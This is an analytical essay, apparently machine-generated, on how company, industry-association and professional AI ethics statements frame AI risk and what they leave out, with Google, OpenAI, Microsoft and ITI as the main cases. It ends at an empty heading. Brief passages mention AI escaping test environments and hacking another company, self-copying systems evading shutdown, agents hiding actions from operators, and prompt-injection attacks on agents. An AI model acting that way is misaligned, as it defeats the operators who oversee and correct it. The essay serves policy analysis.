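# How corporate and professional AI ethics statements frame AI risk and what they omit

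## AI ethics statements and the risks they could name

An AI ethics statement is a public, mostly non-binding text in which an organisation sets out principles or guidance for artificial intelligence (AI). Some are a web page with six or seven short promises, and others run to hundreds of pages. Companies, industry associations, consultancies and professional bodies issue them, as do governments, universities and charities. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a survey for the Council of Europe (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), classes them as soft law, meaning texts that are not legally enforceable but may influence decisions about as much as binding rules do.

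In their AI ethics statements, companies and professional bodies often write about discrimination and loss of privacy but rarely about AI that escapes human control. Whether that omission is a fault depends a good deal on who is writing, for whom, and which risks they could have covered.

### Who writes them, and for whom

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Private companies issued 19 of them, more than any other type of issuer and one more than government agencies. A company's own staff normally draft its principles, with employees, customers, regulators and journalists in mind. Of all 84 documents, 27 addressed several groups, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or employees, and 13 specified no audience. If a company ignores its principles, outsiders can complain but usually cannot force it to act, and the company is free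 to rewrite the principles.

An industry association represents companies in one line of business. Two in the collection are the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association. Association staff write on behalf of members, partly to advise them and partly to tell governments what regulation the industry would accept. A member that ignores the advice faces little consequence, because the association depends on its members and has few ways to punish them. Ienca and Vayena warned of a conflict of interest in this kind of self-regulation, which private actors may promote to avoid binding rules.

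Consultancies sell advice, and their specialists write about AI ethics for current and potential clients. PricewaterhouseCoopers and Accenture had both published frameworks by 2019, which clients are free to ignore. Jobin and colleagues had no separate category for consultancies, so a count by type of issuer can hide whether a firm is making promises about its own conduct or advising other firms on theirs.

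Professional bodies have individual members, such as engineers, programmers and doctors, and committees of practitioners write the texts for their colleagues. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, enforces its general code of ethics, but its statement on algorithmic transparency is only guidance. A complaint about an ACM member must normally arrive within 180 days. The chair of the ethics committee reviews it and may order an inquiry. A member who rejects the outcome can have a hearing before the association's council, where three-quarters of all council members must agree before any sanction takes effect. Sanctions range from a letter of admonishment to suspension or expulsion. The Australian Computer Society's *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints* likewise warns that a breach of the society's code may lead to a disciplinary process.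 Both procedures apply only to members, so the ACM cannot sanction the company that assigned an engineer's work.

### Three documents that are easy to confuse with them

An ethics statement sets out an organisation's values or intentions and mostly has no legal force. An enforceable professional code binds individual members, who can lose their membership for breaching it. A securities filing is a legally required disclosure to investors. In the United States, it must discuss the "material factors" that make an investment speculative or risky, under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*. A frontier safety framework describes which dangerous capabilities an AI developer tests for and what the developer will do if it finds them.

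A company may describe risk very differently in its ethics principles and in its filings to investors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company gave about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also told investors about misuse, autonomous systems acting harmfully without human intervention, and AI concentrating power and wealth. A researcher who reads only a company's ethics principles could therefore conclude that it has said nothing about a risk it has described at length to its shareholders. Reading only the filings could also mislead, because they cover what matters to investors, and harm to other people belongs in them only as far as it could also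 hurt the investment.

### From the first principles to 2026

Most of the early statements appeared within a few years. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 88% came out after 2016. In 2018, Google and the software company SAP published principles, and OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, issued its charter. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, produced *Ethically Aligned Design* in successive versions up to 2019. By February 2020, Ienca and Vayena had found 116 documents, even though they excluded those from intergovernmental organisations.

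General-purpose AI models became a consumer product when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies then began to publish frontier safety frameworks, which deal with what such models might be able to do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, dates the first of these to September 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write a framework, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. The frameworks mostly cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Although they are meant for severe risks, they omit some of them: METR lists misalignment or loss of control by name among the threats covered for only three of the twelve (Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI), and concentration of power for none. Two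 of the frameworks, from Cohere and NVIDIA, include discrimination, which ethics statements ordinarily cover.

In 2025 California's Senate Bill 53 replaced the voluntary framework with a legal duty for large frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models, to write, follow and publish one. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the arrangement, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws cover a handful of developers. Nearly all other organisations can still choose whether to write an AI ethics statement and what to say in it.

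### What a statement could name

To identify what an AI ethics statement omits, a reader needs a list of the risks it could have named. The fullest is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). Its 2026 edition contains 1,725 entries from 74 existing lists and classifications of AI risk, sorted into seven domains with 24 risks.

| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
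| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
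| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races between developers or states; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from several AI systems interacting |

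Discrimination is unequal treatment of people by AI, often based on race, gender or another sensitive characteristic, as when a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men. Loss of privacy happens when a system leaks sensitive personal information or infers it without consent. For example, a chatbot might repeat someone's medical history from its training data.

Misuse at scale is the deliberate use of AI to harm many people, as when a criminal group uses a model to write malware and shuts down a city's hospitals. A person intends the harm, and the model may be working as designed. In misalignment, the AI system itself pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a small laboratory case. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always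 lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop. For instance, a system might copy itself to computers beyond its operators' reach and keep working after they have tried to shut it down. Misalignment makes this more likely, but according to the *International AI Safety Report*, the system would also need the capabilities to evade control and an environment that allowed it to do so. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction.

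Concentration of power occurs when those who own or control advanced AI accumulate power and resources. For example, one company might own the model that a country's banks, hospitals and ministries all depend on, and dictate terms to them. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that raise a system's potential for mass harm, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Here, "severe risks" refers to concentration of power, dangerous capabilities, misuse at scale and loss of control.

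The list of 24 risks is useful for checking what a statement omits, but it has limits. It has no "loss of control" category, so a sentence about AI that no one can shut down might be classified under misalignment, dangerous capabilities or loss of human agency, depending on its wording and who classifies it. Expecting a statement to cover all 24 risks would also be unreasonable. The classifications that Slattery and colleagues examined covered an average of 8, and the fullest covered 20, even though their purpose was to classify AI risks. A two-page corporate text that covered eight would do about as well as the average specialist classification. The repository also contains no estimates of how likely or severe each risk is, so readers need other evidence to judge whether an omission matters.

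### How a few lines frame a problem

Two issuers can name the same risk and leave readers with quite different ideas about it by framing it differently. The standard account, political scientist Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable in a text. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, but it need not do all four. One sentence may do several of these, and many sentences do none. Entman's example was American news coverage during the cold war, in which reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, judged this to be atheistic aggression, and commended US support for the other side.

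Entman held that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that a programme would save 200 people, 72% of subjects preferred it to a gamble, but 22% preferred the same programme when told that 400 people would die.

One of Google's 2018 principles is "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". Google defined the problem as unjust impacts on people, particularly those related to characteristics such as race, gender and income, and named "algorithms and datasets" as the cause. It expressed its judgement through the adjectives "unfair" and "unjust", though it added that fair and unfair biases are not always simple to tell apart. As a remedy, Google said it "will seek to avoid" such impacts.

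The principle performs all four functions of a frame in a few lines, but the frame is narrow. It treats the cause as technical, which leaves out a manager's decision to use a system on job applicants in the first place. It leaves the remedy to Google and provides no regulator and no appeal for the person the system turned down. The choice of "bias" over "discrimination" also has an effect, because bias can be a property of a dataset, while discrimination is something one party does to another, often illegally. Jobin and colleagues noted that private-sector issuers referred to discrimination much less than to fairness or bias.

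A reader can use Entman's functions to ask what harm the issuer of any AI ethics statement names, who suffers it, what causes it, and who must act. The moral judgement is usually in the wording of the answers.

The risks a statement should name depend on the issuer's position. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what 200 large companies acknowledge about AI risk, gives the hypothetical example of a hospital and a retailer that use the same image-recognition model. The hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer and may harm patients if the model is less accurate on darker skin. The retailer uses it to check returned goods and may lose money to fraudsters who exploit the model's weaknesses. Both are deployers, organisations that use AI in their own work, products or services. They control how they use the model but took no part in training it. The company that trained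 it has other responsibilities, so its statement should differ from theirs.

For the severe risks, we also ask how an issuer treats the risk, because so many statements contain no harm, victim or cause to examine. An issuer may discuss the risk, which requires at least what Saeri and colleagues call an acknowledgement, a public statement that the risk exists or is relevant, whether or not the company describes any response. It may dismiss the risk, for example by calling it science fiction that distracts from present harms. It may leave the risk to someone else, as a bank does if it writes that the developer is responsible for a model's safety. Or it may not mention the risk.

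The last case is the hardest to interpret. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can manage a risk without disclosing it. A company can also disclose a risk and do nothing serious about it. An issuer that agrees with the experts who find loss of control implausible could say so, and readers could then dispute it. If the issuer doesn't mention the risk, readers cannot tell whether it dismissed the risk or never considered it.

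## How company principles describe AI risk

Most companies write their AI principles as a list of qualities a good system should have. The policy tracker ConductAtlas lists Microsoft's six as fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. IBM told clients in 2018 that AI should augment human intelligence, that data and insights belong to their creator, and that new technology must be transparent and explainable. Walmart mainly uses AI in its own shops and warehouses, but the pledge it published in 2023 lists similar qualities: transparency, security, privacy, fairness, accountability and "customer-centricity". These lists barely reflect the different responsibilities that a retailer and a software company have for AI.

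### From a worry to a product feature

Suppose an employer uses software to sort job applicants, and rejected applicants never learn why and have nobody to complain to. Company principles usually express this worry as two requirements, that the software be fair and that it be explainable. Engineers can work on both, for example by comparing rejection rates for men and women or adding a screen that shows which factors lowered a score. The principles tend to leave out whether the employer should sort people this way at all and who should hear complaints, which are not engineering questions.

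In *Talking Past Each Other?*, Evers calls this habit tech-solutionism. Companies present a social or political problem as "fixable" through research and better products, which makes it seem natural that only a small circle of technical experts should discuss it. Evers took this idea from earlier scholarship and did not test it. The study examined how Google, Microsoft and the European Commission wrote about ethical AI between 2017 and 2023. While they were discussing only voluntary guidance, the companies and the Commission used largely the same language. After the Commission proposed a binding AI Act in 2021, their real policy preferences became clear and the agreement broke down. Two companies are a small sample, and Evers alone chose which passages to analyse. Still, the result is plausible, because a regulator and the firms it regulates can both endorse words like "fair" and "transparent"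 without agreeing on much.

Treating a risk as a product feature to improve can be useful. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes investment in languages that are poorly represented in typical training data, so that its systems work more reliably in them. A company can agree that AI serves some people worse than others without doing anything about it, but a manager can assign a team to narrow a measurable performance gap between English and, say, Yoruba, and check the result a year later.

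Some risks, such as concentration of power, cannot be restated as properties of a product. However fair, secure and well explained a model is, its owner may still gain too much power from it. Loss of control can be partly restated as "reliability" or "human oversight", but people usually call a product reliable when it works as expected in ordinary use. Whether anyone could stop an AI system that was working against its operators also depends on what the system can do and where it runs, and a supplier can call a product reliable without having considered either.

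OpenAI's 2018 charter shows that a company can include such risks in a short statement of principles. OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It defined artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and worried that the last stage of developing them might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building such a system first. The charter has no principle on discrimination or privacy. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it had little reason to list product features and wrote about its own conduct instead.

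### Google's principles in 2018 and 2025

Google wrote its first AI principles after a dispute with its staff. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that the company had built AI to analyse drone footage for the US military's Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018, and dozens resigned the following month. Google published the principles in June. Coldewey (2018) reported in *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* that chief executive Sundar Pichai called them "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions.

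Google's *AI Principles* of 2018 listed seven objectives, then four kinds of application the company would not pursue. In February 2025 Google replaced them with three headings: "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together".

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits against risks | Go ahead where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks and downsides | Nearly the same test, now the first item under "Bold innovation" |
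| Bias | A principle of its own, naming race, gender, income and other characteristics | "avoid unfair bias", at the end of a line about testing |
| Safety | Cautious design, tests in constrained environments, monitoring after deployment | Rigorous design, testing, monitoring and safeguards; investment in safety research |
| Accountability | Feedback, explanations and appeal; "appropriate human direction and control" | "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback |
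| Privacy | Notice, consent, and control over the use of data | "Promoting privacy and security", with respect for intellectual property added |
| Science | High standards, rigour and open inquiry | Scientific method and open inquiry, with "rapid iteration" added |
| Harmful use by others | "limit potentially harmful or abusive applications", weighing four factors | No equivalent |
| Excluded applications | Four kinds | None |

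Google's 2025 *AI Principles* cover most of the same topics as the 2018 version, so a researcher who only checks which topics appear would find the two fairly similar. But most of the details that would help an injured person are gone. The 2018 version described who might suffer from biased AI and what Google thought caused the bias. The 2025 version has only three words on bias and mentions neither. It also drops the opportunity to appeal, explanations, notice and consent, and replaces "direction and control" with "oversight". The new wording may be only a change of style, but "oversight" could mean watching a system without being able to change what it does.

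Google wrote the 2018 objectives largely as promises, with "we will" in nearly every one. All eleven points of the 2025 version open with a participle, such as "Developing", "Investing" or "Promoting". They read as descriptions of what the company is already doing, which are harder to break than promises.

The four exclusions were the part of the 2018 text that outsiders could most easily have used against Google. The company said it would not design or deploy:

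- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google's earlier list of AI applications it would not pursue was always weaker than a ban. The item on overall harm made an exception for material risks if Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed them. The item on weapons left room for other military work, and Google added that the list "may evolve". Even so, a journalist could have cited the item on weapons to report that a weapons contract broke Google's word. The 2025 text gives no basis for such a report because it doesn't mention weapons or surveillance. Google kept the exception for beneficial risks as a test of benefits against risks, and the commitment to international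 law and human rights as something that human oversight should "align with".

Google explained the change in a post that Common Dreams (2025) reproduced. It argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights, and that companies and governments with those values should work together on AI that "supports national security". Human Rights Watch replied that Google was abandoning red lines it had set for itself. Google's argument is serious when applied to weapons, because if one thinks democracies need capable armed forces, a blanket refusal by their best AI companies is hard to defend. It explains much less well why Google dropped the item on surveillance, which excluded only surveillance that violated accepted norms. A company committed to human rights could have kept that item without giving up much. Google could also have narrowed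 the item on weapons and left the rest of the list in place.

The new order of the headings matches how Google now talks about responsibility in general. On its 2026 policy pages, the company complains that AI responsibility "has come to be associated with avoiding risks" and says that responsibility also includes improving people's lives and addressing social and scientific challenges.

### Severe risks in a separate document

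The same pages present Google's Frontier Safety Framework separately from its principles. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the first version in May 2024, nine months before Google rewrote the principles. For each type of danger, the laboratory sets a threshold, the level of ability at which a model could do severe harm if nobody took precautions. It tests its models as they approach that threshold and sets out how it will respond if one reaches it, for example by guarding the model more closely against theft or restricting its release.

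| Risk | Principles, 2018 | Principles, 2025 | Framework, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Abusive surveillance | Yes | No | No |
| Weapons | Yes, as products Google would not build | No | Yes, as help that a model might give someone making weapons of mass destruction |
| Cyberattacks | No | No | Yes |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs on a large scale | No | No | Yes |
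| AI that automates AI research | No | No | Yes |
| AI that undermines human control | Only as a need for human direction and control | Only as a need for human oversight | Yes |
| Concentration of power | No | No | No |

Most of the severe risks in Google's framework were never in its principles, so it is mostly wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that the company moved them out. Google wrote the framework as a separate document to cover them and left the principles as they were. The exception is misuse. In its 2018 principles, the company promised to limit harmful and abusive applications of its technology, but by 2025 only the framework had anything specific on the subject.

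The split also shows in the technical reports that developers publish with their models. For *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) searched the reports of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for words connected with responsible AI. "Safety" and its variants appeared 184 times, "alignment" 42 times, "fair" 14 times and "privacy" 13 times. "Human rights" did not appear. A company whose principles have separate headings for fairness and privacy may hardly mention either when it writes for engineers. Google's report also has a section on tests of whether its Gemini model is capable of stealth and aware of its own situation, abilities that a model would need to deceive its developers. Google's principles do not indicate that it runs such tests.

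These counts are rough. The keywords together made up 391 of about 98,000 words, or 0.4% (Aaronson and Moreno print it as .004%). "Open" accounts for 53 of the 391, 34 of them in DeepSeek's report, and many of those probably refer to open-source software. DeepSeek used "safety" once, in a chart, so the emphasis on safety comes from OpenAI and Google, not from developers in general.

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, divides the subjects even more sharply. Aaronson and Moreno found that its website does not discuss key parts of responsible AI. Of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Yet its framework, by METR's account, covers misalignment or loss of control by name.

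The case for separate documents is fairly strong. A framework has to specify abilities, tests and responses in enough detail for engineers to act on, and the developer must revise it as models improve. A page of principles for the public can't hold that much detail and would go out of date if it did. The two documents also cover different systems. Bias can arise in any system a company sells, even a simple program that ranks job applications, while help with biological weapons is a concern only for the most capable models. A deployer such as a bank could not test a model for such abilities anyway. Microsoft has made a similar division in its internal standard, where two new chapters separate what developers must do from what deployers must do, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

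A bank's purchasing manager who wants to know a supplier's position on AI risk will probably find the principles first and may well read no further, because the frameworks are long, technical and written about models, while the manager is buying a product. The principles list the risks of AI as bias, privacy breaches and software that does not work properly. That list was perhaps adequate when the product was a program that scored loan applications. It is less adequate when the bank runs AI agents that can move money and change files, because the bank's own staff may have to notice that an agent is hiding something and switch it off.

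Other risks are missing from both documents. Google's principles covered surveillance until 2025, but now neither document does, and neither has ever covered concentration of power. A company can defend leaving a risk out of its principles by pointing to its framework only if the framework covers that risk. A fairly easy fix would be to add a paragraph to the principles listing the severe risks and where the company addresses them.

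### OpenAI's vocabulary

OpenAI often writes publicly about safety and risk, even if most companies write publicly about fairness and privacy and leave severe risks to specialists. In *Competing visions of ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted how often certain words appeared each year in 424 articles from OpenAI's website, dated December 2015 to July 2025. In 2024, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. "Ethics" and related words appeared seven times that year, their highest annual count.

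Over the whole period, only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) contained any form of the word "ethic", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced the appointment of a chief compliance officer, and used the word because it was in his old job title at Uber. OpenAI labelled 52 of its research articles "ethics and safety", but only seven of them used a word for ethics in the text.

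The company's research publications differ slightly. Of 180 that Wilfley and colleagues reviewed, 31 (about 17%) used some form of the word. Two of the three publications that used it most, a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI and a 2020 report on trustworthy AI development, had co-authors from outside OpenAI. Those co-authors may have introduced the word, or academic readers may expect it, but the numbers are too small to tell.

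Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has come to use "safety" mainly to signal compliance, governance and testing, so several hundred mentions of the word should not be read as several hundred warnings about loss of control. The word also appears in "Safety Gym", a set of test environments that OpenAI released in 2019, in "safety bounty", and in the name of a board committee. Counts of "policy" can mislead in a similar way. They surged in 2017 and 2018, well before OpenAI had much to say about government, because in machine learning a policy is the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions. The yearly figures are raw totals, so some of the rise in "safety" may only mean that OpenAI published more.

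Wilfley and colleagues go further and find "significant ethics washing", which means using ethics to improve a company's reputation without being bound by it. The counts don't support that well, because a company that mentions ethics in only one of 26 articles gets little reputational benefit from the word. Their argument makes more sense if OpenAI uses "safety" the way other companies use "ethics". They suggest something close to this when they say that OpenAI folded ethical questions into safety and alignment, which favoured technical staff and marginalised questions of justice. That may be right, but showing it would require comparing what OpenAI said with what it did, which they leave to future research.

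When OpenAI mentions bias or discrimination in its publications, it treats them as a technical or reputational matter, much as other companies turn them into a product feature. OpenAI seems to differ from other companies more in which risks it emphasises than in how it frames them. The comparison is loose, because Wilfley and colleagues studied a decade of news and research articles, while most other studies look at short statements of principle. A company's news pages will contain more about whatever it is working on that year.

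### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which fits neither type of document. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and sets rules for the behaviour of the company's own MAI models. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, had already said in November 2025 that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" and that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

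Microsoft's draft code of conduct on AI has "a single overriding objective", that people keep meaningful control over AI. *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (MediaPost, 2026) quotes Microsoft describing the containment, control and alignment of superintelligent systems as "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced". None of Microsoft's six principles describes AI risk in terms nearly as strong. Before the draft appeared, OpenAI had confirmed that its models escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, as Tilo (2026) notes in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*.

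*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), a close reading for organisations that buy AI, explains that the code takes priority over the policies of the operator (the organisation that builds on the model), which in turn take priority over the user's preferences. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. When it works on its own, it has an agreed stopping point and may not continue past it or restart without new authorisation. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that any other AI systems to which the model delegates work must follow limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions. It also lists prohibitions that neither operators nor users can override, including bans on helping with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

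If a model can only complete its task by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail at the task. Under the code, an agent that reaches its stopping point halfway through reorganising a company's files should leave the job half done and ask. Hennis points out that a model which refuses to finish may be working as designed, and recommends telling the service desk before users complain.

Microsoft's six principles describe the danger as a defective product, whereas the draft describes a model that might itself resist correction, conceal what it has done or extend its goals beyond what anyone asked for. The draft's remedy is also more concrete, because an outsider can't easily test whether a system is "accountable" but could test whether an agent stops when told to and whether its logs are complete.

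Microsoft also openly dismissed the risk of neglecting AI systems' welfare and rights. It wrote in the draft that AI "is not conscious" and rejected legal personhood for AI and "the idea that models might deserve welfare".

When the draft came out, Microsoft said that it was still developing the approach and was not using the document in training. It opened a six-week consultation and planned to publish a revised version in late 2026 to guide development from 2027. Even then, a rule that a model must accept shutdown will not by itself make the model accept it. Microsoft acknowledges this, calling the code a "north star" and not a guarantee of how its models perform today.

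The code is also narrow in scope, applying to MAI models but not to other models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them. A customer can therefore buy two AI features from Microsoft and have only one covered by the code, depending on which model each uses. Microsoft also says that operators are responsible for using the models appropriately, and that the chain of command does not change their legal and contractual duties. Hennis advises buyers to treat the code as evidence of the supplier's position, not as a safeguard, and to ask which family of models each feature uses.

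## What industry associations tell their members and governments

Microsoft could publish a strict draft code because it needed nobody else's agreement, but an industry association can hardly publish a statement about AI risk that one of its large members would reject. In a letter to the leaders of Congress about export controls, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025) described itself as "consensus-driven" and said it was giving its members' collective opinions, not the position of any one company. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) told a Senate committee on ITI's behalf that the association's 80 members include chipmakers, cloud providers, leading AI laboratories and application developers.

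The same warning can affect these companies very differently. A chipmaker loses nothing if its association warns that hiring software may discriminate. A warning that advanced models might escape human control is awkward for the few members that build them, and if lawmakers act on it, the other members feel the effects too. Flynn told the senators that a rule on models changes how cloud companies allocate computing power, and so affects the market for chips. Associations should therefore find it easiest to list risks that every member can deplore and that require none of them to change much. This is an inference from finished texts, which can't show whether a member struck out a sentence on loss of control or nobody proposed one.

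Lawmakers are the other main audience. Company principles mostly describe the company's own conduct, but an association usually also wants something from government. It therefore has reason to pick risks whose remedy is public money, legal protection or a law its members prefer to the alternatives.

### ITI's principles of 2017

ITI published its AI Policy Principles in October 2017. Associations Now (2017) noted that many of ITI's members had also joined the Partnership on AI, but that ITI had interests beyond AI. The principles make five commitments for industry: responsible design and deployment, safety and controllability, robust and representative data, interpretability, and liability. Clarke (2019) reprints them in *Principles for AI*.

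ITI wrote that developers of autonomous systems must have safeguards "to ensure controllability of the AI system by humans". It also accepted a responsibility to avoid misuse, but only misuse that is "reasonably predictable".

Some of the wording is very close to that of the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, had published nine months earlier. Clarke reprints both documents.

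| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | ITI's five commitments, October 2017 |
|---|---|
| Highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that "align with human values" | "Highly autonomous AI systems must be designed consistent with international conventions" |
| Builders have a stake in the moral implications of "use, misuse, and actions" | Industry should recognise "potentials for use and misuse, the implications of such actions" |
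| "a responsibility and opportunity to shape those implications" | "the responsibility and opportunity to take steps to avoid the reasonably predictable misuse" |
| "catastrophic or existential risks" need planning and mitigation | Nothing |
| Strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves | Nothing |
| No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | Nothing |

ITI very likely had the earlier text when it drafted its own. If so, it knowingly left out catastrophic risk. ITI also dropped alignment with human values, which concerns a system's goals, and substituted consistency with international conventions, a legal question that lawyers from dozens of companies could probably agree on more easily.

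The commitments are vague about who is responsible. ITI assigned duties to "technologists", to "industry" and even to autonomous AI agents, which "must treat the safety of users and third parties as a paramount concern". It would be hard to show that a particular member had broken one of these commitments. On liability, ITI acknowledged "concerns" and offered to help develop a reasonable accountability framework for "all entities".

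Its requests to governments were clearer. *Ethical And Legal Aspects Of Development And Implementation Of Artificial Intelligence Systems* says they included investment in AI research, cybersecurity, global standards and a flexible approach to regulation. 9to5Mac quotes the advice that governments should "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes" that could impede AI.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 guidelines and credited ITI with nine ethical aspects, including human oversight and control. It did not credit ITI with fairness, even though ITI promised to test for bias before and during deployment. These marks are the opposite of what people say about industry associations, which is that they address fairness and neglect control. However, the mark for control rests on very little text. ITI wanted safeguards "tailored to the specific context in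 which a particular system operates", which describes an emergency stop on a warehouse robot better than it describes controls on a system that works against its operators.

### ITI on agents and before Congress

In November 2025 ITI published *Understanding Agentic AI*, a paper about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in many steps. Collins (2025), in *ITI Urges Policy Action to Address Agentic AI Risks, Strengthen Governance*, lists the risks it covers:

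- capable models fail unpredictably at basic tasks, and the errors spread through an automated workflow
- attackers manipulate agents through hidden instructions, corrupted training data or unauthorised access to tools
- nobody is clearly accountable when an agent causes harm or departs from what people intended
- users trust agents too much and lose skills

The third item comes closest to loss of control, but ITI treated it as a question of who is accountable for the outcome. An agent that keeps going after its operator tries to stop it is a different problem, because by then it may be too late to assign blame.

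ITI's recommendations included a national AI strategy and, as Dille reports, newer government computer systems and better-organised government data, so that agencies can use AI agents. Several ITI members sell what agencies would need to buy to make these changes. ITI had given members more practical advice in an earlier accountability framework. According to MeriTalk, that framework divided duties between developers and deployers and covered frontier models.

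In testimony to Congress in June 2026, Flynn named only two dangers from AI: malicious hackers, and foreign adversaries who try to copy American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. He supported more than a dozen bills, on subjects including export licences, the electricity grid and critical minerals. He mentioned neither loss of control nor discrimination, and he listed privacy among the "unfounded" concerns that allies have about American technology. On jobs, he said current evidence indicates that AI is "shifting and creating jobs, not replacing them".

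In this testimony, Flynn mostly named dangers that Congress could address by helping ITI's members. This differs from the usual pattern, in which everyone names the common risks and nobody names the severe ones. The hearing was about innovation, affordability and "American dominance", so nobody would expect the testimony to cover AI ethics fully.

ITI has nonetheless supported an institution that deals with severe risks. ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) asked Congress to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law, and warned that other countries might otherwise "write the rules for this powerful technology". Flynn asked Congress to do the same for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that assesses what frontier models can do, and to increase its funding. Searching ITI's texts only for phrases such as "loss of control" would miss this support.

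### Broader business lobbies

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a roadmap for responsible AI in January 2022. Its ten principles cover bias, transparency, data, security, staff, monitoring and company governance, and none of their headings names a severe risk. Most of its members run companies that deploy AI, such as airlines and banks, so the omission is easier to defend than it would be for the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents companies that build AI models.

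In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, the bill would require frontier developers to adopt risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, and would replace a "patchwork of state regulations" with one national standard on catastrophic risk. TechNet, a lobby of technology executives, welcomed the bill as a contribution to the debate without fully endorsing it. It said America needed a federal framework for evaluating "national security risks", but did not specify which risks.

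Technology companies have wanted a single national standard for some time. MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* reports that ITI's president asked the White House and Congress for one that overrides state AI laws. TechNet's statement does not mention state laws, so any account of its motive is a guess. But a lobby has less reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk when a federal bill on the subject would also give its members one set of rules.

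### The Partnership on AI

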